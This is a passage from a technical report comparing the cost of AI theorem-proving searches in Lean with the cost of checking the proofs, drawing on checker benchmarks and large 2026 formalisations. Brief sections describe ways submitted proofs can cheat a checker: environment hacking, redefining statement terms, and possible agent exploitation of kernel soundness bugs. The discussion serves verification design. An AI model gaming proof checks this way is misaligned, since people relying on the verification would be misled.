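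Moalla and colleagues calculate their costs from recorded token use and model providers' prices, so the totals leave out the cost of the computers that ran Lean. This omission probably matters little when a problem costs hundreds of dollars, but it could matter when one costs $1.08, which would pay for about 22 CPU-hours at 5 cents each.

The hardest problems still cost much more than the rest. Aleph Prover's average cost per problem on PutnamBench rose from $23 with 500 solved to $54 with 637, $68 with 668 and about $74 with all 672. These averages imply that each additional solution cost roughly $150 to $170 between 500 and 637 solved, $300 to $360 between 637 and 668, and $1,000 for the last four, depending on whether the averages cover all the problems or only the solved ones. Changes to the prover between runs may explain some of the increase, but the pattern is the same as AlphaProof's.

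Better models have also made difficult problems cheaper to solve. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of a PhD qualifying exam, h1 solved 81 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at $113 per problem. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 90 at $38 per problem.

The software around the model can matter as much as the model. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors, and newly written text costs far more than text the model has already processed and stored. Less reasoning can also raise the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of those problems at $20.63 each when set to reason briefly, and 99 at $5.34 each with more reasoning.

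The compute needed to find a proof therefore depends on both the theorem and the prover, and it has fallen quickly. This helps anyone who has to produce proofs for a gate, but it weakens the argument that checking takes little compute compared with finding, at least for problems that have become easy. If search compute keeps falling and checking times don't, the ratio between them will shrink.

Some low dollar figures reflect pricing rather than less computation. *Beyond the Library* reports a workload that cost less than $5 per problem on a flat-rate subscription but would have cost about $29 at the provider's metered rates.

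### The searches that fail

A failed search produces no proof to check, so it has no ratio of search compute to checking compute and is easily left out of reported figures. Developers often report the compute used on the problems they solved. Unsolved problems usually take more, because searches on them tend to use the whole budget.

MerLean-Prover's results show how much failed attempts can add to the cost per proof. Its developers list costs for the ten theorems it proved on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. Moalla and colleagues put the average at $118.35. If each of the 13 failures had cost only as much as an average success, the cost would be $272 per completed proof.

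Moalla and colleagues calculated the average cost of single attempts by h1 at five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It was $121 counting only successful attempts and $138 counting all of them. Since 82.5% of attempts succeeded, each proof cost about $167 on average ($138 divided by 0.825), which is the relevant figure for someone buying proofs.

Even $167 is too low, because it excludes one of the six problems in the original comparison. Erdős problem 125 was dropped because all sixteen of h1's attempts ended when Lean ran out of time, leaving no successes from which to calculate an average cost.

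The difference was larger on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved all 12. Moalla and colleagues put the cost at $29.01 per problem when they took the best of six runs and left out the failures, and at $105.82 when they allowed four attempts at each problem.

The older sampling experiments had the same problem on a larger scale. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's largest search left 36.5% of miniF2F, or 89 problems, unsolved. It used up to 204,800 generations on each of them, so as many as 18 million generations produced no complete proof.

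Developers can save much of this compute by stopping searches sooner. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) finds that giving an agent a fixed number of steps is very inefficient, and that many provers make hundreds of expensive model calls per problem. It proposes a controller that monitors the search and cuts unnecessary attempts. But a search about to succeed can look much like one that never will, so the controller may stop too early and lose proofs.

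Benchmarks probably understate the problem for a gate. Most of their statements have known proofs, whereas an AI system's claims about its own output may be false or too hard for it to prove. h1 tried 236 targets listed as open research problems and settled eight. It also found several statements that were false only because of formalisation errors, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing assumption.

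Searching for a disproof alongside a proof can reduce the compute wasted on false statements. Some of the 2024 IMO problems required an answer as well as a proof, so DeepMind had a language model propose 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth, the hardest in the competition.

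## What checking a Lean proof costs: elaboration and the kernel

Lean takes much longer to turn proof scripts into terms than to check the terms. A chart in Ullrich's 2024 slides, *Are We Fast Yet*, breaks down the time Lean needed to build Mathlib from source, up to about July 2023.

| Activity | Share of build time |
|---|---|
| Type-class inference | 45% |
| Tactics other than the simplifier | 16% |
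| Running interpreted code, and other elaboration | 13% |
| Simplifier | 11% |
| Importing files and compiling | 5% |
| Kernel | 4% |
| Parsing | 0.2% |

The labelled shares add up to about 94%.

Type-class inference is a search for facts that mathematicians usually leave unstated. To apply a lemma about commutative rings to two real numbers, Lean needs a proof that the real numbers form a commutative ring. If Mathlib records only that they form a field, Lean has to find the rule that every field is a commutative ring. A search can require a long chain of such rules, and many of the rules Lean tries don't help. An ordinary formula requires several searches, since even a plus sign needs one.

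The simplifier rewrites a goal using equations from the library, and it tries many that don't apply. Other tactics also run searches, such as looking for a proof of an inequality. Lean runs some tactics through an interpreter, which is slower than running machine code.

The kernel does not repeat this search. The term already contains the ring structure that inference found and the equations that the simplifier used, so the kernel only has to check that their types match. If the simplifier tried a thousand equations before finding one that worked, the term contains only that one.

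On a 32-thread desktop processor, the whole build took 21 minutes, or about 5 hours of single-core time. The kernel accounted for 4% of the single-core time, about 12 minutes. Lean 3 needed 23 hours of single-core time, so better software can make elaboration much faster. Three changes to Lean 4 cut the build time by 25%, 20% and 15%. Two of them concerned unification, in which Lean matches expressions that still have unknown parts.

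### What the kernel does with a term

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents a second version of Lean's kernel, written in Lean instead of C++. Both versions infer the type of each part of a term, unfold definitions where necessary, and test whether two expressions are equal by computation.

Suppose `h` is a proof of `Even (10 + 10)`, and a term passes it to a lemma that requires a proof of `Even 20`. The kernel infers the type of `h` and compares it with the type the lemma requires. Both start with `Even`, so the kernel compares `10 + 10` with `20`. It unfolds the general-purpose `+` until it reaches addition of whole numbers. That addition is one of about 15 functions the kernel can evaluate directly, so it gets 20 at once and the types match.

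The kernel tries fast tests before slow ones. As *Lean4Lean* describes, the kernel immediately accepts two expressions as equal if they are the same object in memory or if it has already shown them to be equal. It treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal without comparing their contents. If both sides apply the same function, it compares the arguments first and unfolds the function only if the arguments differ.

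Checks become slow during unfolding, because each definition can expand into a larger expression that contains more definitions. Carneiro calls the worst case "galactically large". His checker relies on the same shortcuts as the official kernel, and he designed it for real Lean projects, not for input written to slow it down.

The shortcuts nearly always work on Mathlib. In a forum thread titled *Lean4Lean*, which predates the paper of the same name, Carneiro (2023) reported that only 53 Mathlib declarations took his checker more than a second, and that together they took less than five minutes. The slowest took 35 seconds, or 17.5 seconds with the official kernel. Another theorem took the official kernel 9.4 seconds, during which it inferred types for just over a million subterms.

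Carneiro thought basically all the slow declarations were bad proofs, in which the kernel had to unfold something unexpected. Many came from category theory and algebraic topology, where even stating a goal can depend on equality by computation. Almost none of Mathlib's large tactic-heavy proofs were on the list. He described these as slow for the elaborator but "quite light on the kernel". A script that Lean takes a long time to process can therefore still produce a term that the kernel checks quickly.

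### The Lean Kernel Arena

The best current measurements of kernel checking come from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for programs that check Lean proofs. Breitner's forum thread about the project, *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), listed five checkers in February. By 28 November the benchmark had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program.

Each checker reads exported proof terms from a text file, so no tactics run during the tests. The suite contains 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases for which either verdict is acceptable. Some files are only a few hundred bytes long, while others hold whole libraries or very large individual proofs, including one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. The ranking sorts checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and finally by speed.

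The largest file is a complete export of Mathlib. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives its size as 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines. Of the 36 entries, 25 accepted it within the time limit of 68.7 minutes.

| Checker | Language | CPU time on Mathlib | Memory | Invalid tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63.0 s | 5.0 GB | 0 |
| gruszka | Rust | 77.2 s | 2.7 GB | 0 |
| mathgraph | Rust | 87.4 s | 4.6 GB | 0 |
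| rpylean | Python | 96.3 s | 4.4 GB | 4 |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB | 0 |
| Official kernel, development version | C++ | 27.3 min | 9.9 GB | 0 |
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB | 0 |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB | 0 |

The Arena calculates these times by counting the instructions that a checker executes and dividing by a fixed rate of 6 billion per second, which makes results from different computers comparable. The official kernel's 33.7 minutes represent about 12 trillion instructions. A real processor may be faster or slower, and Ullrich's slides use a rate of 8 billion instructions per second, which would give 25 minutes. The method also ignores parallelism. Because nanoda uses four threads in the Arena, its 16 minutes of CPU time could take as little as four minutes of elapsed time.

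Checking Mathlib takes little compute by any of these measures. The library has more than 200,000 theorems, so the official kernel takes at most 10 milliseconds per theorem on average, including the time spent checking definitions. At 5 cents per core-hour, checking the entire library once costs just under 3 cents.

The Arena's results also allow a rough update of the 4% figure. Ullrich gave no new breakdown for the build he timed in 2026, but the official kernel's 33.7 minutes in the Arena are about 15% of that build's 3.6 CPU-hours. The two measurements used different machines and versions of Mathlib, and the Arena's time includes reading a huge text file, so 15% could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It suggests that the kernel's share has grown, as it would if elaboration became faster and the kernel didn't, but elaboration still accounts for most of the work.

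Memory limits how many checks one machine can run at a time. A server with 64 GB could check six copies of Mathlib at once with the official kernel, or 23 with gruszka.

### Why some checkers are much faster

The checker nanoda takes about half as long as the official kernel to check Mathlib. Chris Bailey, who wrote it, explained in Breitner's thread that nanoda can use simpler data structures and memory management because it only does checking, while the official kernel also has to support the rest of Lean.

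Bailey's second reason, which he called more speculative, concerns variable names. To check the body of a function, a kernel must give the function's argument a temporary name. If it always generates a new name, the same expression looks different each time it is checked. nanoda numbers variables by how deeply they are nested, so a repeated expression is more likely to look the same, and nanoda can reuse the earlier result.

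These reasons account for a factor of two, but nano-lean is 32 times as fast as the official kernel on Mathlib. Its lead varies widely between tests. It is 13 to 41 times as fast on the nine largest files, only about twice as fast on one test of matrix multiplication, and more than 10,000 times as fast on one small test designed to measure performance. Simpler data structures can't produce a gap that large, so on that test nano-lean must be avoiding nearly all of the work the official kernel does.

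Checking time can depend heavily on implementation details such as caching. Lean4Lean's first version checked Lean's own code in 21 seconds, compared with 15 for the official kernel, but was still running on Mathlib after eight hours. Carneiro found several performance bugs, including one in the cache that stores earlier results. After they were fixed, Lean4Lean checked all of Mathlib in 31.5 minutes.

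Checking times can therefore fall a lot without any change to the proofs. If search keeps getting cheaper, a gate could keep its cost advantage by switching to a faster checker. However, rpylean, which checks Mathlib in 96 seconds, accepted four invalid proofs in other tests, and that would disqualify it for use in a gate.

### The cost of loading Mathlib

For a short proof, importing the library can take most of the checking time. A competition proof typically begins with `import Mathlib`, which makes the whole library available. According to Ullrich, this took 10.6 seconds in Lean 3 and 1.5 seconds in Lean 4. Lean 4 saves the processed library in the same form that it uses in memory, so the operating system can map the files straight into memory and Lean doesn't have to rebuild anything. This increased the disk space needed from 436 MB to 3.1 GB. In 2026, Ullrich reported that a later reorganisation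 of Lean's files had cut the memory needed for the import by 48%.

Loading Mathlib takes 150 times as long as checking an average Mathlib theorem in the kernel. A prover that makes 1,000 attempts and restarts Lean for each one uses 25 core-minutes just to load the library. A server that loads Mathlib once and keeps it in memory can avoid most of that loading time.

The time for a complete source check also depends on the script. The 2026 build took about 1.5 CPU-seconds per Mathlib file, and an average file has more than 20 theorems. A competition proof that takes as long to elaborate as one of these files would need about 3 seconds, half of it for loading. Machine-written proofs often use tactics that run long searches, so 3 seconds is closer to a minimum than to a typical time for them.

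An external checker avoids both the import and the elaboration, but it has its own fixed overhead. An exported proof includes every definition and theorem it depends on, directly or indirectly. Contributors to Breitner's thread gave the example of `Nat.add_succ`, a basic fact about addition that takes two lines to write and 572 lines to export. The export of a proof that draws on advanced parts of Mathlib can include much of the library, and a checker that relies on no earlier checks has to check all of that too.

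Starting the checker also takes time. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, the official kernel needs about 32 milliseconds and 92 MB of memory for even the smallest file. nanoda needs about 0.4 milliseconds and 3 MB (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "nanoda"*). Checking a million tiny proofs separately would therefore take about nine core-hours with the official kernel and about seven core-minutes with nanoda.

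The table compares these options for a proof whose own term takes 10 milliseconds to check. Meta's prover h1, with an inexpensive model, cost an average of $1.08 per PutnamBench problem, and the last column divides that figure by the cost of the check.

| What the recipient runs | Core time | Cost at 5 cents per core-hour | Search cost divided by checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel check of the new term, with Mathlib already loaded | 10 ms | $0.0000001 | 7.8 million |
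| The same, including loading Mathlib | 1.5 s | $0.00002 | 52,000 |
| Source check, including loading Mathlib | 3 s | $0.00004 | 26,000 |
| Kernel check of the proof and all of Mathlib, with nano-lean | 63 s | $0.0009 | 1,200 |
| The same, with the official kernel | 33.7 min | $0.028 | 38 |
| The same, with the official kernel and then nanoda | 49.7 min | $0.041 | 26 |

A Putnam proof probably takes longer than 10 milliseconds to check. If it took a second, the ratio in the first row would fall to 78,000. The last three rows would hardly change, because Mathlib accounts for nearly all the time in those rows.

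A gate doesn't have to recheck Mathlib for every submission, because it can check one version of the library once and then check only what each new proof adds. Lean4Lean works this way by default. The gate then has to make sure that each submission uses the library it checked and not an altered copy.

### Accepting source or accepting terms

Hatfield's *zero-trust AI benchmark* (2026) describes a simple gate that accepts Lean source. He gave a model 297 formalised conjectures, compiled its proofs, and treated every warning as an error. He also banned 19 words, including `sorry`, and had Lean list the axioms each proof depended on.

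Other Lean users replied that some scripts would pass these tests without proving the theorem, for instance by redefining a term in the statement to make the theorem easier. They recommended Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for judging submitted proofs, and Hatfield agreed to adopt it. The benchmark's only success then turned out to be a trivial bound that was already in the literature and had been mislabeled, a mistake no proof checker could have caught.

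A gate that accepts source code has to run the sender's tactics. A sandbox protects the computer, but a tactic might still add a theorem to Lean's list of proved results without sending a proof to the kernel. Lean users call this environment hacking. The gate also has to do the elaboration, and the sender controls how much computation that takes.

If the gate accepts exported terms, the sender does the elaboration and the gate receives only text. Breitner calls this "a nice safe walled garden", in which the only question is whether a text file contains a good proof. The gate relies on the program that reads the file, because a misreading could change the theorem's statement. It also has to compare the theorem and its axioms with what was requested, since a valid file may prove something else.

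The files can be large, and a bare term is harder to read than a script. This is probably a good trade for a public gate that receives proofs from strangers. A company that runs both the prover and the gate saves less, because it still has to elaborate each proof on the prover's side, though it avoids repeating that work at the gate.

### What each checking tool adds

lean4checker guards against environment hacking, because a theorem that bypassed the kernel the first time has to face it when the tool replays the saved terms. In October 2023, a full replay of Mathlib took 21 minutes on one core. If the gate trusts the imports, the added work is loading the library and checking one file.

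The protection lean4checker provides is limited. Jason Rute pointed out in Breitner's thread that it doesn't check which axioms a proof uses or whether the sender has deleted the theorem in question. In Hatfield's thread, James Hanson wrote that it was "really only good for catching basic environment hacking".

Comparator covers these gaps by comparing the theorem and its axioms with what the user asked for. That comparison should take little time, so Comparator spends nearly all of its time on elaboration and the kernel replay. Elaboration may take seconds or hours, depending on the script. The replay takes longer when a proof depends on more of the library.

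nanoda protects against a different problem, a bug in the official kernel. Bailey wrote it independently, so a false proof would have to get past two separate programs. Since 2024 it has also been able to restrict proofs to a list of permitted axioms, as Bailey (2024), in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)*, announced. Running it after the official kernel adds 47% to the checking time for Mathlib.

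A second checker can have its own bugs. In January 2026, one of the Arena's tests showed that nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements weren't propositions. Breitner said that nobody could use this to prove a falsehood, and Bailey soon added the missing check.

Lean4Lean is a weaker second check because Carneiro translated it directly from the C++ kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the C++ kernel's bugs. But Carneiro can prove theorems about Lean4Lean's code in Lean, and he has already proved parts of the kernel correct. The work has also exposed one soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false statement pass.

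Carneiro reports that Lean4Lean runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. On Mathlib, it was 48% slower in October 2023 and 20% slower in the Arena. It accepted no invalid proofs in the Arena but rejected seven valid ones, so requiring proofs to pass Lean4Lean would exclude some valid ones.

If nano-lean replaced nanoda, a second check of Mathlib would add only 3% to the official kernel's time. nano-lean passed all 247 tests that have a required verdict, but it is recent and wasn't among the Arena's five checkers in February 2026, so other people have had less time to look for its bugs.

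## Two very large proofs of 2026, measured on both sides

In August and September 2026, AI agents at two companies completed formal proofs far larger than anything on a benchmark. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. OpenAI's agents found a new proof about the equations of fluid motion and then formalised it. Together, the companies and outside testers have published enough figures to compare the effort of finding a proof with the effort of checking it.

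### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics, much of which Mathlib didn't contain. Buzzard leads a human-run project to formalise the theorem, funded until 2029. For now, even that project assumes some results from the 1980s.

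Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7–17 August. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally told the agents which tasks to do first. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

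According to Anthropic, the agents produced about six billion output tokens using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. That is about 570 tokens for each non-boilerplate line. If a line of Lean takes around 15 tokens, the agents wrote nearly 40 times as much text as they kept. The rest was reasoning, failed proofs, messages and reviews. Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true as written, which caught several false ones. On the last morning, a reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

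The search probably used more than six billion tokens, because that count appears to cover only the successful run. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Work from those attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

### How Prove2Me reduced compilation

The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, designed with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents used this tree to decide what to prove next.

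Suppose theorem C depends on theorem B. In an ordinary Lean project, Lean has to process B's file, including its proof, before it can start on C's. If someone edits the proof of B, Lean normally has to reprocess C and everything that depends on it, even though the statement of B hasn't changed.

Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files. If theorem C depends on theorem B, the proof of C imports only the statement of B, with `sorry` standing in for B's proof. An agent can therefore prove C before anyone has proved B, and Lean doesn't have to recompile C when B's proof changes. With dozens of agents editing thousands of proofs at once, this must save a lot of computation, though Anthropic doesn't say how much.

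These separate checks don't verify the whole proof. If C's proof used B and B's proof used C, both files would compile but the argument would be circular. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August, one agent told the project's readers to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

Proving each theorem in isolation also made the final source longer. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude estimated that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files are word-for-word repeats of statements in other proof files. About a fifth of the lines in those files are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Another 31% of the bytes are preambles that turn off parts of the library to keep each proof's environment the same. Prove2Me reduced compilation during the search, but anyone who builds the finished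 proof has to elaborate all this repeated material.

### Checking 13 million lines

The morning after the run ended, Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform. The next day, they built everything as a single Lean project, which rules out circular arguments. The build fails if the final theorem depends on `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the version the agents proved.

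According to Claude's assessment, a clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. An outside measurement is roughly consistent with this. The Next Web reports that Buzzard counted 13.4 million lines and found that they take nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine. If both figures are right, Mathlib would take about 18 minutes there, twice what Ullrich measured on his server, which is a believable difference between two machines.

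The proof has five to six times as many lines as Mathlib, and each line takes three to four times as long to compile, possibly in part because the proof uses heavier automation. About 11,700 of its files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may use, some at up to 2,000 times the default and some with no limit. Mathlib has five such settings. A check that enforced Lean's default limits would probably reject this proof, although it is correct.

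The team then ran two outside tools. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. nanoda, with small published changes for speed, accepted every declaration. Anthropic gives no times for these checks, but a rough estimate is possible from the 33.7 minutes the official kernel took to check Mathlib. Scaling that time by the number of lines gives a little over 3 hours on one core, and scaling it by build time gives about 11 hours. Kernel time doesn't follow either measure closely, so the true figure could lie outside that range.

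Buzzard also checked for cheating, since an agent could in principle exploit a soundness bug like those recently found in Lean. He asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left roughly 100 lines to examine. He told Anthropic that the result assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

Source code also goes out of date. Moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. A gate that accepts source would have to keep the original version of Lean available or repeat this work.

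### Finding a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down is one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite.

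The run began on 1 September. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof after about 88 hours. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times the Fermat total. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

OpenAI's staff steered the search more than Anthropic's did. A team of nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours finding a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others.

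According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, or $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This agrees only roughly with the executives' figure, because OpenAI found the proof with a more capable model and hasn't published that model's running costs.

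The other 170 billion tokens went to the remaining problems, and the Euler proof is the only other solution in OpenAI's announcement. A company that wants to solve any one of several famous problems should count all $15 million as part of the cost.

### What the Arena checked

The Lean Kernel Arena includes a 1.5 GB test called `navier-stokes-euler`. Judging by the name, it is an export of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository. The repository contains three main results. Two establish the Navier–Stokes breakdown for every positive viscosity, one in unbounded space and one in space that repeats periodically. The third is the Euler result. Like any export, the file also includes whatever the proofs use from Mathlib.

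The official kernel takes 11.2 minutes to check the proof by the Arena's instruction-based timing, and nano-lean, the fastest checker, takes about 16 seconds. For its size, the machine-written proof takes the official kernel only about a third longer to check than Mathlib, which people wrote: 7.5 minutes per gigabyte compared with 5.7.

Of the Arena's 36 entries, 27 accepted the file, eight didn't complete the test, and one, Lean4Lean, rejected it after 76 seconds. The fault is probably in Lean4Lean, because the Arena lists acceptance as the expected result and Lean4Lean is sensitive to the version of Lean it was built with. A process that required Lean4Lean to accept the file would have rejected a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem.

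OpenAI gives the commands for building the proof from source but not how long the build takes. If the work splits between elaboration and kernel checking in the same proportion as for Mathlib, the build would need about 75 core-minutes. Judging by the Fermat build, machine-written proofs may need much more, but even a hundred times as much would cost about $6 at 5 cents per core-hour.

Human review was incomplete when the result appeared. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, but said the proof's importance still depended on further scrutiny. The written proof is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Reviewers who trust Lean still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the official problem.

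### The ratios in time and money

A comparison in dollars requires several assumptions. The table uses a price of $50 per million output tokens for both runs, since neither company has published a price for its internal model. At that price, the Fermat search would cost $300,000. The checking cost is based on 5 cents per core-hour and includes all 96 cores for the Fermat build, even if some are idle. The elapsed search times are 11 days for Fermat and 105 hours for Navier–Stokes, including formalisation.

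| Proof | What the recipient runs | Time to check | Cost to check | Ratio in elapsed time | Ratio in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | Source build on 96 cores | 5 h 52 min | $28 | 45 | 11,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | Official kernel on one core | 11.2 min | $0.009 | 560 | 700 million |
| Navier–Stokes | nano-lean on one core | 16 s | $0.0002 | 23,000 | 29 billion |

The search costs exclude the tokens the agents read, the computers that ran Lean, the staff, and GPT-6 Astra's tokens during formalisation. Including these would raise the dollar ratios. A lower token price would reduce the ratios, but even at $5 per million tokens the Fermat ratio would be about 1,100.

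Much of the difference between the two proofs' ratios of finding cost to checking cost arises because the Fermat figure uses a source build and the Navier–Stokes figure uses a kernel check. If a kernel check of the Fermat proof takes 3 to 11 core-hours, it costs 15 to 56 cents, and the ratio rises to between half a million and two million. For Navier–Stokes, a source build costing $6 would lower the ratio to about a million.

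The elapsed-time ratios are much smaller than the dollar ratios. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent a century. The Fermat ratio of 45 is especially low because the check needs a large server for nearly six hours.

That wait matters to anyone who runs a gate, whatever the ratio. Few people own a machine with 512 GiB of memory, and a server that is building the Fermat proof can't do much else until it finishes. The money matters less, since the build costs $28, less than half of what Aleph Prover spent on an average Putnam problem.

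### Discovering a proof and formalising one

The Fermat agents had to express a published proof in Lean, so their $300,000 doesn't include the cost of discovering the proof. The Navier–Stokes agents had to discover their proof first, and nearly all the known cost comes from that stage.

A gate requires formalisation even when a correct informal proof already exists. For Navier–Stokes, this added 17 hours to an 88-hour search, or about a fifth. Formalisation alone took 91 times as long as the official kernel's check. The ratio in dollars can't be calculated because OpenAI hasn't published the token count. For Fermat, the whole search was formalisation of a theorem that mathematicians already accepted. It cost roughly $300,000, and the build added only $28. This strongly supports the objection that the final check is the wrong cost to look at.

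Part of that expense could count as an investment, because the agents had to build a large body of theory that Mathlib lacked. Buzzard considers such proofs robust enough for others to build on. But the agents proved the major theorems only in the special cases they needed, and the repository includes a warning not to cite them as the general results. In its assessment, Claude recommends using the files as a reference for new, human-led work on Mathlib, so later projects would have to redo some of the work.

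Most theorems don't need so much new theory. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used Prove2Me with three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days.

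## How long, automation-heavy machine proofs affect checking

A line of Anthropic's Fermat proof takes three to four times as long to compile as a line of Mathlib, possibly because it uses heavier automation. Provers learn to write this way in training because a proof that Lean accepts normally earns the full reward, however long or slow it is. A strong tactic raises the chance of success by filling gaps that the model hasn't worked out, and a second tactic helps if the first fails.

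*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) gives an example from the 1990 Putnam competition. The problem defines a sequence by its first three terms and a rule for the rest, and the solver has to prove that the nth term is n! + 2ⁿ. A proof by Goedel-Prover-V2 states this formula four times and lists seven tactics in a row for the main case. Counting each Lean word or symbol as a token, the proof is 320 tokens long, although a 34-token proof is enough.

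Goedel-Prover-V2 tends to write long proofs even when it starts from shorter ones. When Gu and colleagues used it to repair shortened proofs that had failed, most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals.

A short machine-written proof can also rely on automation. In the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a reader posted one of AlphaProof's Putnam proofs. The proof is only about 30 lines long, but it calls the tactic `norm_num` seven times and uses `nlinarith` for the central inequality. It failed on the reader's newer version of Lean because another tactic it used, `field_simp`, had changed.

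### What tactics add to the proof term

How much a tactic adds to checking time depends on whether its work ends with elaboration or continues in the kernel.

| Tactic | What it looks for | What goes into the proof term | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `simp` | Equations that rewrite the goal into a simpler form | The rewrites that worked | Mostly elaboration |
| `linarith` | Multiples of known linear inequalities that add up to a contradiction | The multiples, and a proof that the terms cancel | Mostly elaboration |
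| `nlinarith` | The same, after multiplying known inequalities together | The same, with only the products it needed | Elaboration, often heavily |
| `omega` | A contradiction among linear facts about whole numbers | A derivation that uses lists of coefficients | Mostly elaboration, with some arithmetic in the kernel |
| `norm_num` | The values of numerical expressions | The steps of the calculation | Both |
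| `grind` | A contradiction, using equalities, library theorems, cases and arithmetic | The steps it needed, some of them as calculations | Usually elaboration, sometimes the kernel |

`simp` often rewrites something deep inside a formula. If it replaces `x + 0` with `x` inside `f (g (x + 0))`, the proof term has to show that the equation still holds after applying `g` and then `f`, so large formulas produce longer terms. When the two sides of an equation are equal by computation, `simp` may record no step, and the kernel has to repeat the computation to check the equality.

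`norm_num` does little searching, so finding and checking its proofs take closer to the same amount of work. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, it rules out odd divisors one by one up to the square root. That takes about 500 steps, and the kernel checks them all. Each step is fast because the kernel has built-in arithmetic for whole numbers.

`grind` is the newest of the six. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) compares it to a virtual whiteboard. It writes down known facts, merges expressions it has proved equal, adds library theorems that match what is already there, and splits the problem into cases. Separate solvers handle linear integer arithmetic and polynomial equations. Slides on Lean's website describe the output as ordinary proof terms, but the arithmetic solvers prove some steps by reflection, so the kernel has to run part of the calculation itself.

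Redundant steps also differ in the work they add. A tactic that fails or changes nothing adds only elaboration time. If a script proves a fact and never uses it, the proof of that fact usually stays in the term, so the kernel checks it too.

### Finding the multipliers for an inequality

If a and b are at least 0, then a²b + ab² ≤ a³ + b³. In Lean, one tactic proves it:

```
example (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
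    a^2 * b + a * b^2 ≤ a^3 + b^3 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The hint in square brackets is the fact that (a − b)² is at least 0. `nlinarith` starts by assuming that the inequality is false, which gives it four facts: the hint, the two hypotheses, and this assumption. It multiplies them in pairs, including each fact with itself, to get ten products. (It also adds squares that it finds in the goal, so the real list is longer.)

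The tactic then has 14 inequalities and needs a multiplier for each, zero or larger, so that their weighted sum is a contradiction. It treats every product of variables, such as a²b, as a separate unknown, which turns the problem into a linear one that a standard optimisation method can solve. In this case, 11 of the multipliers are zero and the other three are 1. They select these facts:

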